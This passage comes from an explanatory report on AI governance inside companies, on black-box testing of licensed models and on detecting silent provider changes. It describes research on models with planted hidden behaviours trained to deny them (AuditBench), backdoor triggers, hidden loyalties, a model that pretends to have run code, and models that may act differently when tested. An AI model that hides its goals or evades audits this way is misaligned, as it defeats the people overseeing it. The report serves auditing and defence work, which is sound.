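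Afterwards, seven of the eight agreed that governance competed with product improvements for time and resources. A safety team with its own budget would face less of this competition. According to Ali and colleagues, product managers controlled the money and the schedule, and responsible AI staff sometimes had to ask them to pay for tests or better data. Deng and colleagues report that staff working to product teams' budgets and deadlines often managed only superficial checks. If testing the drug maker's assistant requires pharmacists to compare 1,000 summaries with the original reports, the department that wants the assistant should not be able to cancel the test by refusing to pay for it.

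The evidence on reporting lines is the weakest. Surveys record whom AI governance staff report to, most often the general counsel in the IAPP's sample, but none of these field studies compares teams with different reporting lines. The people Ali and colleagues interviewed cared more about whether a senior manager would support them. One former engineer said that sometimes no vice president would back the team if it got in the way of a launch. Frequent reorganisations also broke up working relationships, and one intern had three bosses in three months. A team may do better reporting indirectly to someone who is willing to delay launches than directly to an executive whose bonus depends on them.

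*Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that every company using frontier models should be able to name the person who has the right to stop a system, not just to recommend stopping it. It compares this to a rocket launch, where a single "no-go" is enough to hold the countdown. It says the company should also name who is accountable when a deployment goes ahead despite a serious warning. The paper argues for how companies should work and offers no evidence that companies where someone has the right to stop a system have fewer accidents.

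The fieldwork mostly describes what happens when nobody on the safety side has that right. One of Ali and colleagues' interviewees left the company whose AI ethics work he had started, because he expected to have to deliver bad news before launches without any protection. They also cite a survey in which 80 per cent of algorithm auditors had made recommendations that were not carried out. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026) compared four organisations and found that all had public commitments and governance frameworks, but their ethics staff had limited authority over strategic decisions under pressure. In *Beyond the principle-practice gap* (2026), one participant wanted to spend time with the future users of a tool for detecting forced labour, but the fellowship funding the work provided neither the resources nor the mandate.

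Deng and colleagues found that review boards, which could have the right to stop a deployment, are still fairly rare and often lack clear authority.

A review gate and a right to stop projects probably work best together. A project team can complete the review and ignore the result if nobody has the right to stop the project, and the person with that right may hear about the project too late if there is no gate. A budget helps produce the test results that would justify stopping a project. Testing these claims would require records from many companies of which projects their reviewers stopped, which ones went ahead despite objections, and what happened next.

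### Companies outside the technology industry

Much of this research comes from technology companies in Western countries. Only nine of the 161 studies in the review included participants from Asia. Drug makers, consumer goods companies and consulting firms differ from technology companies in ways that could strengthen or weaken a safety team.

Regulation is probably the largest source of difference between companies. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), an interview study, found that governance varied most by industry. Companies in regulated industries largely followed external rules, while business services firms without a regulator had to write their own. One bank required human review for every AI system. An employee at another company said policies were still emerging after nearly everyone had started using AI.

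Quality units at drug makers already have a power to refuse that many of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed lacked. But regulation does not guarantee good reviews. Deng and colleagues describe studies of finance, human resources and healthcare in which organisations formally required fairness tests but rarely assigned people with the skills to run them.

The pressure to launch may also be weaker in some of these companies. A shampoo maker does not need to release its internal chatbot before a competitor does, so a month's delay might do little harm. Delay would matter more if a department expected the tool to save it money, or if a consulting firm had promised a client an application by a certain date.

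Consulting firms resemble the organisations in these studies more closely. Some of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed worked at such firms. The staff Nahar and colleagues observed also worked to client deadlines, and one team filled in its risk templates for a client's benefit. A drug maker that receives a risk assessment from its consultants could ask when they wrote it and what they changed as a result.

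The study by Jafari Meimandi and colleagues is the closest match for consumer goods companies, although it excluded purchased AI. Its findings on advisory rules and unclear escalation probably also apply to licensed models, because they concern how the company makes decisions. Findings about technical work are less applicable, because many of the fairness methods in the older studies involve changing the training data or retraining the model, which a company that licenses its model usually can't do.

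## What testing without the weights can and cannot find

A company that licenses a model from a developer can send it as many test requests as it can pay for. Casper and colleagues argue that this kind of black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. They were writing about outside auditors examining a developer's system, but most of their reasons also apply to a customer.

### The argument that queries are not enough

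A language model accepts far more possible inputs than anyone could try, so testers have to guess which ones matter. For example, a drug maker will test its summarising assistant on misspelt medicines because it knows nurses misspell them, but it probably won't test a report with the patient's own emails pasted underneath until someone has seen one. According to Casper and colleagues, having to guess makes black-box tests unreliable for finding failures that ordinary test sets miss, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) and backdoors (behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger).

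Black-box testers also cannot study the parts of a system separately. Suppose the assistant refuses to summarise a report about an overdose. The model may have refused, or a filter run by the provider may have blocked the request. The drug maker needs to know which, because rewording the system prompt might stop the model from refusing but have no effect on the filter.

The drug maker can at least examine the parts of its own application. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) therefore calls a company that deploys someone else's model the typical "grey-box" investigator. Casper and colleagues, however, use that term only for access to some information from inside the model.

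Test results depend on the questions testers choose. Casper and colleagues point out that a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination and still reason in a biased way. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct the answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. A drug maker therefore has reason to test on its own confidential reports as well as on public benchmarks.

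The model's explanations of its own behavior are also unreliable. If the drug maker asks the model why it left out the second medicine, the company will get a plausible answer, but research cited by Casper and colleagues found that such answers tend not to match the model's reasoning. Reading the text of that reasoning might help, but Anthropic encrypts Claude's before returning it to API users.

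A tester can instead change one detail at a time, such as the name of the medicine, and see whether the omission disappears. Casper and colleagues warn that such methods can misidentify the cause. This approach works for a single request but is awkward in longer conversations. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, Claude Fable 5.2 returns an error if a tester edits an earlier message and then sends back reasoning from a later turn.

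A tester with the weights has more options, such as calculating how small changes to an input would affect the output and using this to search directly for inputs that cause failures. Customers without the weights can get some of the same benefit by developing attacks on an open model and then trying them on the closed one. Researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 this way.

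Access to the weights can also provide evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of testing whether a model tailors its answers to a user's politics. A black-box tester can only collect examples in which the answers do not change, but a tester with the weights can also check whether the model's internal activity differs between users who call themselves conservative and liberal. If no classifier can distinguish the two groups from that activity, the answers are unlikely to depend on the user's stated politics.

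### The reply that queries test the real system

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) compares access to the training data, the training procedure, the model's design without its weights, and the finished model. The same data or design can produce models that behave differently, so only the finished model shows how a particular system behaves. The paper likens black-box testing to crash-testing a car, and testing with access to the weights to crash-testing the car and also inspecting every component.

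Cen and Alur conclude that black-box access is the minimum for a meaningful audit, though not always sufficient. In one of their examples, Facebook's ranking algorithm gave emoji reactions five times as much weight as "likes" from around 2017, which unintentionally amplified emotional content. Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019. An auditor who had seen the training procedure might have questioned the weighting much earlier.

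Black-box tests are also practical because they do not depend on how the model works. The drug maker can run the same 1,000 reports through two competing models before choosing one. The results are guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice only if the tests use the same prompts, documents and settings as real use, and if the model does not behave differently when it detects a test. Cen and Alur therefore go too far when they describe the results of such audits as guaranteed to be faithful, though they acknowledge elsewhere that preventing developers from manipulating audits is an open problem.

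The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Casper and colleagues are mostly concerned with ruling problems out, while Cen and Alur ask what minimum an auditor needs. A deployer has the narrower question of whether the model is good enough for a particular job, and can answer much of it by querying the model.

Cen and Alur also treat an audit as a statistical test, which starts from a presumption. If a company presumes that its assistant is safe until tests show otherwise, it can keep that presumption by testing very little. If it presumes that the assistant is unsafe, as Unilever does with its default red rating, the people who want to launch the assistant have to show that it is safe.

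### How much a clean test result proves

Suppose the assistant drops a medicine from a summary with probability p. If the tests are independent, the probability that n tests all pass is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this probability to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 tests without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/3,000, or 0.1 per cent. That is 1,000 failures in a million uses. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The true rate may be much lower, but the tests do not show that.

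The formula (1 − p)^n also gives the chance of missing a rare fault altogether. The last column of the table applies it to a fault that affects one request in 10,000.

| Clean tests | Upper bound on failure rate | Failures this allows in a million uses | Chance of missing a 1-in-10,000 fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 | 90% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 74% |
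| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 | 5% |

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) derives the same relationship in terms of the number of queries needed. A tester needs at least ln(1/η)/ε queries to have a probability of at least 1 − η of detecting a behaviour triggered by a share ε of test inputs. For a 95 per cent chance, that is about 3/ε queries.

If a pharmacist needs six minutes to compare each summary with the original report, checking 3,000 tests takes 300 hours. A company can have another model do the checking, but if that model catches only 80 per cent of the errors, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1,000 to 1,250 in a million. Even with perfect checking, a single failure in the 3,000 tests would raise the bound to about 1,600.

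The tests also have to be independent. Running 100 reports 30 times each produces 3,000 results, but if a fault depends on the kind of report, the company has only 100 independent tests for it, and the upper bound on its rate is about 3 per cent.

Tests that do not resemble real use are an even bigger problem. Suppose the assistant always fails on reports in Portuguese, and only one in 10,000 of the drug maker's test reports is in Portuguese. The assistant has a 74 per cent chance of passing all of 3,000 randomly chosen tests. If the company then launches it in Brazil and Portuguese reports rise to a fifth of the total, the assistant will fail on a fifth of all reports.

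Srivastava proves that no statistical method can fix this. For any method of estimating the risk from random tests, there is a possible model for which the average error is at least (δL/4)(1 − ε)^m, where δ is the share of real inputs that trigger the bad behaviour, ε is the share of test inputs that do, m is the number of tests, and L is the harm the behaviour adds on a scale from 0 to 1. In the Portuguese example, with L set to 1, this minimum is about 3.7 percentage points, far more than the 0.1 per cent that 3,000 clean tests seemed to guarantee.

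But the drug maker does not have to choose its tests at random. If it expects to launch in Brazil, it can test the model on 300 reports in Portuguese and will see the fault at once. It can do the same for each site, type of medicine and kind of document it expects, so the company's knowledge of its own work can matter more than the number of tests.

Choosing tests carefully works only for conditions that someone has thought of. Srivastava also considers triggers scattered so unpredictably that a tester learns nothing from earlier answers. If such triggers cover a fraction ε of inputs, the chance of hitting one in m queries is at most mε. For example, 3,000 queries have at most a 3 per cent chance of finding a trigger that covers one input in 100,000. These are worst-case results about models that someone could build, and they don't show that any commercial model has such triggers.

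Real use will eventually expose some of the faults that tests miss. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that users and outside researchers often see behaviour that does not appear in controlled tests, although developers have the deepest technical access. A fault that occurs in one of every 10,000 summaries will appear about 100 times in a million. It may have affected patients by the time anyone notices it, so companies have reason to check outputs after launch as well as testing beforehand.

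### The AuditBench experiment

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared what testers can find with and without access to a model's internals. The researchers planted 14 kinds of behaviour in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. One copy always flattered the user. Another gave only positive feedback to people who said they were researchers at Anthropic, and a third subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions.

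The researchers trained each behaviour into four copies of the model, for a total of 56. They trained half of these on 6,000 conversations, 3,000 of which demonstrated the behaviour, and the other half on 40,000 invented documents that described the model as having it. They then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess to the behaviour. The stronger method, KTO, penalised confessions as well as rewarding denials.

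An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model. It wrote up to about 25,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and then gave ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if another model judged any of the ten to be right. The agent investigated every model 16 times with each of 13 tool configurations, for a total of 896 runs per configuration.

In the simplest configuration, the agent could only chat with the model and set its system prompt. The others added one tool each:

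- Text completion: the model continues a piece of raw text, as if finishing a document.
- User-turn sampling: the model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply.
- Prefilling: the tester writes the beginning of the model's answer and the model has to continue from there.
- Petri: the agent reads transcripts from an automated tool that has already tested the model in many invented scenarios.
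- Tools that use the internals: two ways of altering the model's internal activity as it answers, and three ways of translating that activity into something readable.

The first three tools also came in a "scaffolded" version, in which a second model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts and the agent received all the results at once.

| What the agent had in addition to chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
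|---|---|
| Text completion, scaffolded | 58.0% |
| User-turn sampling, scaffolded | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, scaffolded | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user-turn sampling or prefilling, not scaffolded | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Altering the internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

All five tools that used the model's internals did worse than the three scaffolded ones. Pushing the model towards honesty hurt performance the most, because the model often reported faults it did not have and the agent followed these false leads.

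Different tools helped with different behaviours. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation only when a user mentioned specific legislation. The agent identified this in one run out of 16 with plain chat, eight with a tool that breaks the model's internal activity into labelled features, and 15 with scaffolded text completion. None of the internal tools helped with the model that flattered Anthropic researchers, but scaffolded user-turn sampling succeeded in 14 or 15 runs out of 16. The model wrote messages from imaginary users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent could use these to decide what to investigate.

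The average success rate was 58.0 per cent, but the two halves of the benchmark differed widely. On models trained on invented documents, scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6 per cent of runs with the weaker method of concealment and 82.6 per cent with the stronger one. Given the overall average, this implies a rate of only about 31 per cent on models trained on conversations. A model trained on documents describing its own fault may reproduce them when a tester asks it to complete a document, so part of the tool's success comes from how the researchers planted the behaviour.

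The hardest models to test were trained on conversations and then put through the stronger concealment method. With these models, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

### Why AuditBench does not settle the argument

AuditBench weakens the claim that access to a model's internals always leads to a better audit. In this experiment, a good way of generating prompts helped more than that access. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the auditing agent often failed to use its tools' output, and that it never tried plain text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. Even if a drug maker obtained a model's weights, it might be no better off without someone who could interpret them.

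But the models were small compared with frontier models, and the researchers planted each behaviour deliberately. Faults that emerge by accident during training may leave fainter traces. The investigator was also a single, fairly small model, and a stronger one might have used the internal tools better. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports that automated auditors' results can be sensitive to the extra material they are given, such as a codebase or earlier test transcripts.

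AuditBench also defines success generously. The agent always had to make ten guesses, so a successful run could contain nine wrong ones. The success rate therefore does not show how often the agent would wrongly flag a harmless model. Most of the researchers were at Anthropic or on its fellowship programme, and Anthropic keeps its weights private, so it benefits from a finding that outsiders can do well without them. However, the researchers released the models and code, so others can repeat the work.

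The benchmark also left out some methods that Casper and colleagues had in mind, such as retraining a model to see what emerges. Two later studies suggest that this omission matters. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of copies of a model with known behaviours and used them to develop a small add-on that makes a model describe what it has learned. On the AuditBench models, an agent with this add-on succeeded in 59 per cent of runs, compared with 53 per cent for the next-best tool. These results may not be comparable with the earlier figure of 58.0 per cent, because Sheshadri and colleagues retrained some models and reran their experiments after finding a fault. The add-on often reports behaviours that a model does not have.

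In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) made five models with hidden behaviours and five similar models without them. They could not tell the two groups apart using ten prompting techniques, with 100 answers per model for each. They then trained the models on blatant examples of the behaviour but let only about 5 per cent of the trainable weights change. The models that already had the behaviour picked it up faster than the others.

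The same method worked on a public model that sometimes pretends to have run computer code. With 5 per cent of the trainable weights, the model showed this behaviour at 64 per cent of the level that full training produced. For two behaviours the model was not known to have, the figure was zero. A tester has to suspect a behaviour to write the examples, but does not need to know what triggers it. Kane and colleagues have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

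Black-box testers still struggle to detect deliberate concealment. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found that their standard prompting techniques never exposed a narrow hidden loyalty unless the tester already knew whom the model favoured.

### Which of the successful tools a customer can use

The three best tools in AuditBench all count as black-box, but they need more than an ordinary chat interface. Plain chat scored 35.5 per cent, and Sheshadri and colleagues describe it as similar to what most model APIs offer.

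Text completion has almost disappeared from the major closed models. Anthropic labels its text completion interface "legacy" and warns that future models will not work with it. OpenAI announced years ago that it had no plans to release new models on its equivalent, and a post on its developer forum, *Deprecation notice*, gives 28 September 2026 as the shutdown date for three older models that used it.

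Anthropic has also withdrawn prefilling, which it documented as a feature in 2025. ProAndMax, in *Fixing the Claude 4.6 prefilling removal with one import change*, complained that the company had removed it from Claude 4.6 without a transition period. In June 2026 a user posted the resulting error message, which required the conversation to end with a user message, under the title *Claude Opus 4.6 has become unusable*. Anthropic may have had safety reasons, since attackers also use prefilling to push models into answers they would otherwise refuse.

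In user-turn sampling, the tester ends the prompt just after the marker that opens the user's turn, and the model writes the user's message. An ordinary chat interface doesn't allow this because it adds the markers itself and returns only the assistant's reply. A tester can ask the model to imagine what a user might write, but the model then answers as the assistant, which may hide what user-turn sampling would reveal.

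A customer of these providers therefore cannot expect to reach 58.0 per cent. It can still use the other part of the best-performing method, having a second model write many varied prompts. Without scaffolding, the three special tools did no better than plain chat, so much of the gain seems to come from combining them with many prompts. AuditBench did not test scaffolded prompts in plain chat, the version most deployers could use. The Petri transcripts came closest, but their standard scenarios mostly concerned high-stakes sabotage and were not designed to find all 14 behaviours.

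Providers could offer more access without handing over the weights. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their own analyses on the provider's servers or work in secure rooms at its offices. Kane and colleagues think providers could adapt fine-tuning services to support their method, although OpenAI is withdrawing its self-serve version. Hiring an outside auditor does not guarantee more access. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), third parties often get only black-box access, and the developer decides whether to give them more.

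### Which risks a deployer can assess

Errors on the company's own tasks are the easiest to assess, because its staff know what a good answer looks like. Bias in how the company uses the model can be nearly as easy to assess. New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to have them audited for bias, and the auditor compares the rates at which the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If a tool selects 40 per cent of women and 50 per cent of men, the women's rate is 0.8 times the men's. The law concerns outcomes, so Cen and Alur doubt that an auditor with suitable data needs more than black-box access. But the rules do not allow auditors to guess applicants' sex or ethnicity, so a company that never recorded them may have too little data.

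Data leaks are partly within the company's control. The drug maker can enter an invented patient into its system and check whether another user can retrieve the name, but it cannot test what the provider stores.

Fine-tuning can have unintended side effects. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some of their models had started adding invented user messages to the end of their answers, which happened in about 20 per cent of 11,060 transcripts. They traced this to faulty examples in the training data for the stronger concealment method. They found the problem by reading outputs, which a deployer can also do, and could explain it because they had the training examples. A deployer that fine-tunes a model through an API has its own examples, but not the provider's original training data.

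A model's training data can contain serious problems. Casper and colleagues cite audits that found previously overlooked hateful and sexual material in widely used training datasets. A customer without access to the data may notice a biased or offensive answer but cannot trace it to its source.

A test that draws out a dangerous capability, such as helping someone make a weapon, proves more than a test that doesn't. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) explains that black-box results depend on how the evaluator tries to draw the capability out. If a shampoo maker's staff fail to do so, that may only show that they lack the expertise.

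The ratings below assume a deployer with chat access to a closed model and full access to its own application.

| Risk | How well a deployer can assess it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on its own tasks | Well | It can compare outputs with the originals and calculate an upper bound on the failure rate |
| Bias in its own use | Well, if it has data on the people affected | It can compare outcomes between groups, though not establish why the model treats them differently |
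| Data leaks | In part | It can test its own application but not the provider's storage |
| Effects of its own fine-tuning | In part | It can run the same tests before and after, but may miss changes outside those tests |
| Rare triggers | Hardly at all | A behaviour with probability p escapes n tests with probability (1 − p)^n, and the trigger may never appear in the tests |
| Hidden objectives | Hardly at all | The model may behave normally in every test, and the most useful black-box tools are often unavailable |
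| Training-data problems | Hardly at all | It sees the answers but not the data, so it cannot trace a problem to its source |
| Dangerous capabilities | Hardly at all | A failed attempt may reflect the tester's lack of skill, and further training could bring out abilities that prompts do not |

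## How a deployer can tell that the model has changed

A drug maker's test results can go out of date even if the company doesn't change its software, because the provider can change the model. The EU's draft Annex 22 would require drug makers to assess every such change, which they can do only if they know about it.

### What can change under the same name

Some model names are aliases. For example, gpt-4o points to whichever version OpenAI currently prefers, while gpt-4o-2024-11-20 is "pinned" to one version. *LLM Code Smells* (2026), a catalogue of common faults in software built on language models, lists relying on an alias as a fault, because the application can start behaving differently without any change to its code. Anthropic's aliases for older models typically moved to a new version within a week of its release, according to Anthropic's *The next generation of Claude Models*.

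Since the Claude 4.6 generation, Anthropic's pinned model names have had no dates, so customers can no longer recognise them that way. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the model behind each pinned name stays the same for the lifetime of the name. However, *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) points out that Anthropic can still change the request router, safety filters and sampling logic around the model, which it describes as causing "minor differences".

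A company that hosts a model can compress it, for instance by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, which makes the model cheaper to run. The model's hidden instructions, called the system prompt, can also change. In three incidents in 2025, users of the social network X received a version of xAI's Grok with a modified system prompt. Some changes are accidental, such as the routing errors that affected up to 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites these errors as a reason for customers to run their own checks.

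### Requests that go to a weaker model

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it announced that some requests would go to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Separate AI systems called classifiers look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), fewer than 5 per cent of sessions triggered the classifiers on average, and users would always be told.

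That average is a poor guide for a drug maker, because Anthropic had set the classifiers to redirect most requests about biology and chemistry. A company that thought it was testing Fable 5 on side-effect reports could have been testing Opus 4.8 much of the time. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, explains that customers can also choose to have flagged requests refused instead of redirected.

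The drug maker therefore needs to record which model answered each request. Suppose Fable 5 makes no errors on its share of the test reports and Opus 4.8 makes errors on 2 per cent of its own. If 60 per cent of requests go to Opus, the overall error rate is 1.2 per cent. If Anthropic then adjusts the classifiers and 90 per cent go to Opus, the rate rises to 1.8 per cent, although neither model has changed.

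Anthropic adjusted one of the classifiers within weeks. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5, and Anthropic suspended access for all users the same day. It restored access on 1 July with a new cybersecurity classifier that flagged harmless coding requests more often, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The model's name stayed the same, so a customer that missed Anthropic's announcement would have needed its own tests to notice the change.

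### Testing whether two samples come from the same model

Large changes are easy to see. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) found in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84 to 51 per cent between its March and June 2023 versions. Smaller changes are harder to detect because even an unchanged model's answers vary.

A deployer can use a hypothesis test to judge whether the model's answers have changed between two periods. The starting assumption, or null hypothesis, is that both sets of answers come from the same probability distribution. The deployer rejects it only if the two sets differ more than chance would plausibly explain.

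Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, developed a very cheap test of this kind. It uses the probabilities that some APIs report for the most likely next tokens:

1. Send the prompt "x" and ask for a single token. Record the logarithm of each reported probability.
2. Repeat this many times, because the numbers fluctuate slightly with the provider's hardware and with other customers' requests.
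3. Do the same in a later period.
4. Average the readings for each token in each period, and calculate how far apart the two averages are.

The test statistic S is the mean of these differences:

S = (1/n) Σ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

Here n is the number of different tokens, āᵢ is the average log probability of token i in the first period, and b̄ᵢ is its average in the second. An invented example with three tokens looks like this:

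| Token | First period | Second period | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The" | −0.70 | −0.90 | 0.20 |
| "It" | −1.40 | −1.30 | 0.10 |
| "X" | −2.30 | −2.00 | 0.30 |

The differences add up to 0.60, so S is 0.20. To check whether that is unusually large, the tester mixes the readings from both periods, splits them at random into two equal groups and calculates S again. If only 4 of 1,000 shuffles produce an S of at least 0.20, the p-value is 0.004, and the tester can conclude that something changed.

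Running the test every hour, or 8,760 times a year, would produce about 440 false alarms at the common threshold of 0.05. For their field study, Chauvin and colleagues therefore counted a change only if S was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint (one model as served by one provider) and exceeded 1.0, which means that the tokens' probabilities changed by an average factor of more than about 2.7. The change in the table would not have met these criteria.

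### What hourly checks of 189 endpoints found

Chauvin and colleagues checked 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months in 2025. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Of these changes, 34 were in open-weight models, which anyone can download and host.

Open-weight models made up most of the sample, but that explains only part of the difference. OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure had 3 changes in a combined 11.3 years of monitoring, or about 0.3 per endpoint per year. The other seven providers, which host open-weight models, averaged about 1.1. OpenAI's 19 endpoints had no changes. This is mildly reassuring for a company that licenses a closed model directly from its developer, though the strict rule would have missed small changes.

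In June and July 2025, the researchers asked some providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. None of them confirmed a specific change, so all 37 changes are still only suspected.

The researchers also compared their method with two others on 290 deliberately altered copies of five small open models. The accuracy score in the table is the probability that a method rates an altered model as more different than an unaltered one, so guessing would score 0.5.

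| Method | Cost per year | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|
| Log Probability Tracking | $0.14 | 0.92 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | $332 | 0.88 |
| Comparing longer answers to 25 prompts | $146 | 0.67 |

The costs are for one round of requests an hour at GPT-4.1 prices. A comparison needs several rounds, so detecting a change takes some hours even with the cheap method.

Many deployers cannot use this method, because only 23 per cent of the endpoints that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a service that resells access to many models, reported probabilities. A company that licenses GPT-6 Astra would not get the probabilities it needs for this method or for the word-by-word guardrail in the GSK prototype.

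### Methods that need only text

A customer can always compare samples of the model's text. In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) had each of five older OpenAI models write 2,000 reviews, 1,200 news stories and 1,200 tweets. They measured features such as emotional tone and range of vocabulary, then used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the full distribution of a feature in two samples. The test could distinguish the models, but it requires a lot of text.

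*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents B3IT, a method that needs far less. It looks for prompts where two different tokens are almost equally likely to begin the response. When the temperature, which controls randomness, is set to zero, the model should always produce the most likely token. But when two tokens are tied, tiny fluctuations in the calculation decide between them, so both appear when the same prompt is repeated. Even a slight change to the weights can break the tie, so that the same token appears every time.

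To find such prompts, the tester sends many random ones three times each and keeps those that produce more than one answer. The researchers then used five prompts, collecting 50 reference answers to each and three new answers at every check. If two answers to each prompt are exactly tied in likelihood, an unchanged model gives three identical answers to any one prompt a quarter of the time, but does so on all five prompts in only about one check in 1,000.

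B3IT reached an accuracy score of 0.9 at a cost of about $2.20 a year. The closest competing method that used only text cost $67 to reach 0.88. In a field test of 53 endpoints over 23 days, the researchers found eight lasting changes. The public changelog of one host, Together AI, confirmed one of them, in which the company had redirected the name of an old Mistral model to an entirely different model.

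These endpoints cost an average of $0.38 per million input tokens, compared with $10 for Claude Fable 5 at its launch. The method also failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the tester could not see the first token. It may therefore not work on some of the models that large companies license, unless the companies can switch the reasoning off.

Partial substitution, where only some requests go to another model, takes more requests to detect. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) gives the number as

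m = ln(1/δ) / (εq)

where ε is the share of requests that go to the substitute, q is the chance that one of its answers gives it away, and δ is the accepted risk of missing it. In a test with a small open model and a compressed copy, q was 0.42 on a well-chosen prompt. If a tenth of requests went to the copy, 72 requests would give a 95 per cent chance of detecting it. On a poorly chosen prompt q was only 0.06, close to the rate of false alarms, so more requests would hardly help.

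*API-TAIL* (2026) addresses partial substitution by calculating how likely the advertised model was to produce each answer. The deployer must be able to run that model on its own hardware or rented machines to do this, which rules out closed models. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026), about services that resell access to models, warns that a different system prompt or sampling setting can look like a different model. A deployer should therefore keep its own settings fixed when it runs these checks.

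### Changes within one pinned version

Some OpenAI APIs return a label, the system fingerprint, that is meant to identify the configuration behind each answer. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, collected 69,600 of these labels over two months by sending the same prompt to six OpenAI model names. Even the steadiest pinned version returned 37 different labels, and the most common appeared in only 18.8 per cent of answers, so an alarm that went off at every new label would be useless. OpenAI has since marked the field as deprecated and left it out of its newer API.

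A new label does not prove that a model's answers changed. Comparing its answers to matching questions from different dates provides better evidence. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* did this for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a pinned model, using trials from June and August 2026. At the low reasoning setting, the model reasoned before answering in 59 per cent of the June trials and none of the August trials. With reasoning off, the effect of the order of the answer options roughly halved, while the effect of reversing the question's wording stayed exactly the same. The model also began refusing two questions about veterinary cases.

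The researchers found no notice of these changes and could not identify the cause. The halving was measured on only 11 matched groups of questions, though two larger comparisons gave similar results. A company that tracked only the question's wording would have concluded that nothing had changed.

Ristea and Mavroudis propose a more reliable kind of label. Protected hardware would sign each answer together with proof of the weights and settings that produced it. This would require the provider to cooperate, and the equipment does not yet exist at commercial scale.

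### Whether the model became safer or less safe

A change can be an improvement. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) tested three successive versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on requests to persuade people of harmful things. On topics such as committing physical violence, the latest version attempted this about 50 percentage points less often. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that ChatGPT-5 also improved, though its name in the API stayed the same. In long conversations in August 2025, it showed about ten times as many harmful behaviours as helpful ones, and in October the ratio was roughly the opposite. Another team produced the August results, but results for the older GPT-4o were similar in both months, so a difference in testing methods is a less likely explanation.

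Log Probability Tracking and B3IT would not distinguish such an improvement from a deterioration. For that, the deployer has to compare how the two versions handle its own work. *RADE* (2026) suggests counting how often the outcome changes:

D = Pr[g₁(x) ≠ g₂(x)]

Here g₁(x) and g₂(x) are the outcomes that the old and new versions produce for request x, such as answering, refusing or passing the case to a person. If 15 of 500 old reports have a different outcome after an update, D is 3 per cent, and a pharmacist can read those 15. D does not count a summary that still arrives but now leaves out a medicine, so the company also has to check the content.

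*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a method for detecting changes in traits such as compliance with harmful requests. The tester first compares two samples from the same unchanged model to measure how much they differ by chance. The tester then asks the old and new versions the same questions and, if no difference appears, reports how large a change the test could have missed.

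Kaplan fine-tuned two small open models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. One of the models could reason before answering. Its answers looked normal with reasoning on, even when three-quarters of the training examples were harmful, but with reasoning off its behaviour worsened steadily as the harmful share grew. If larger models behave similarly, the change in Claude Sonnet 4.6 would matter for safety, because a provider that reduces how much a model reasons could expose faults that earlier tests missed. Kaplan recommends testing with reasoning both on and off.

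### Rerunning tests, holding a release and falling back

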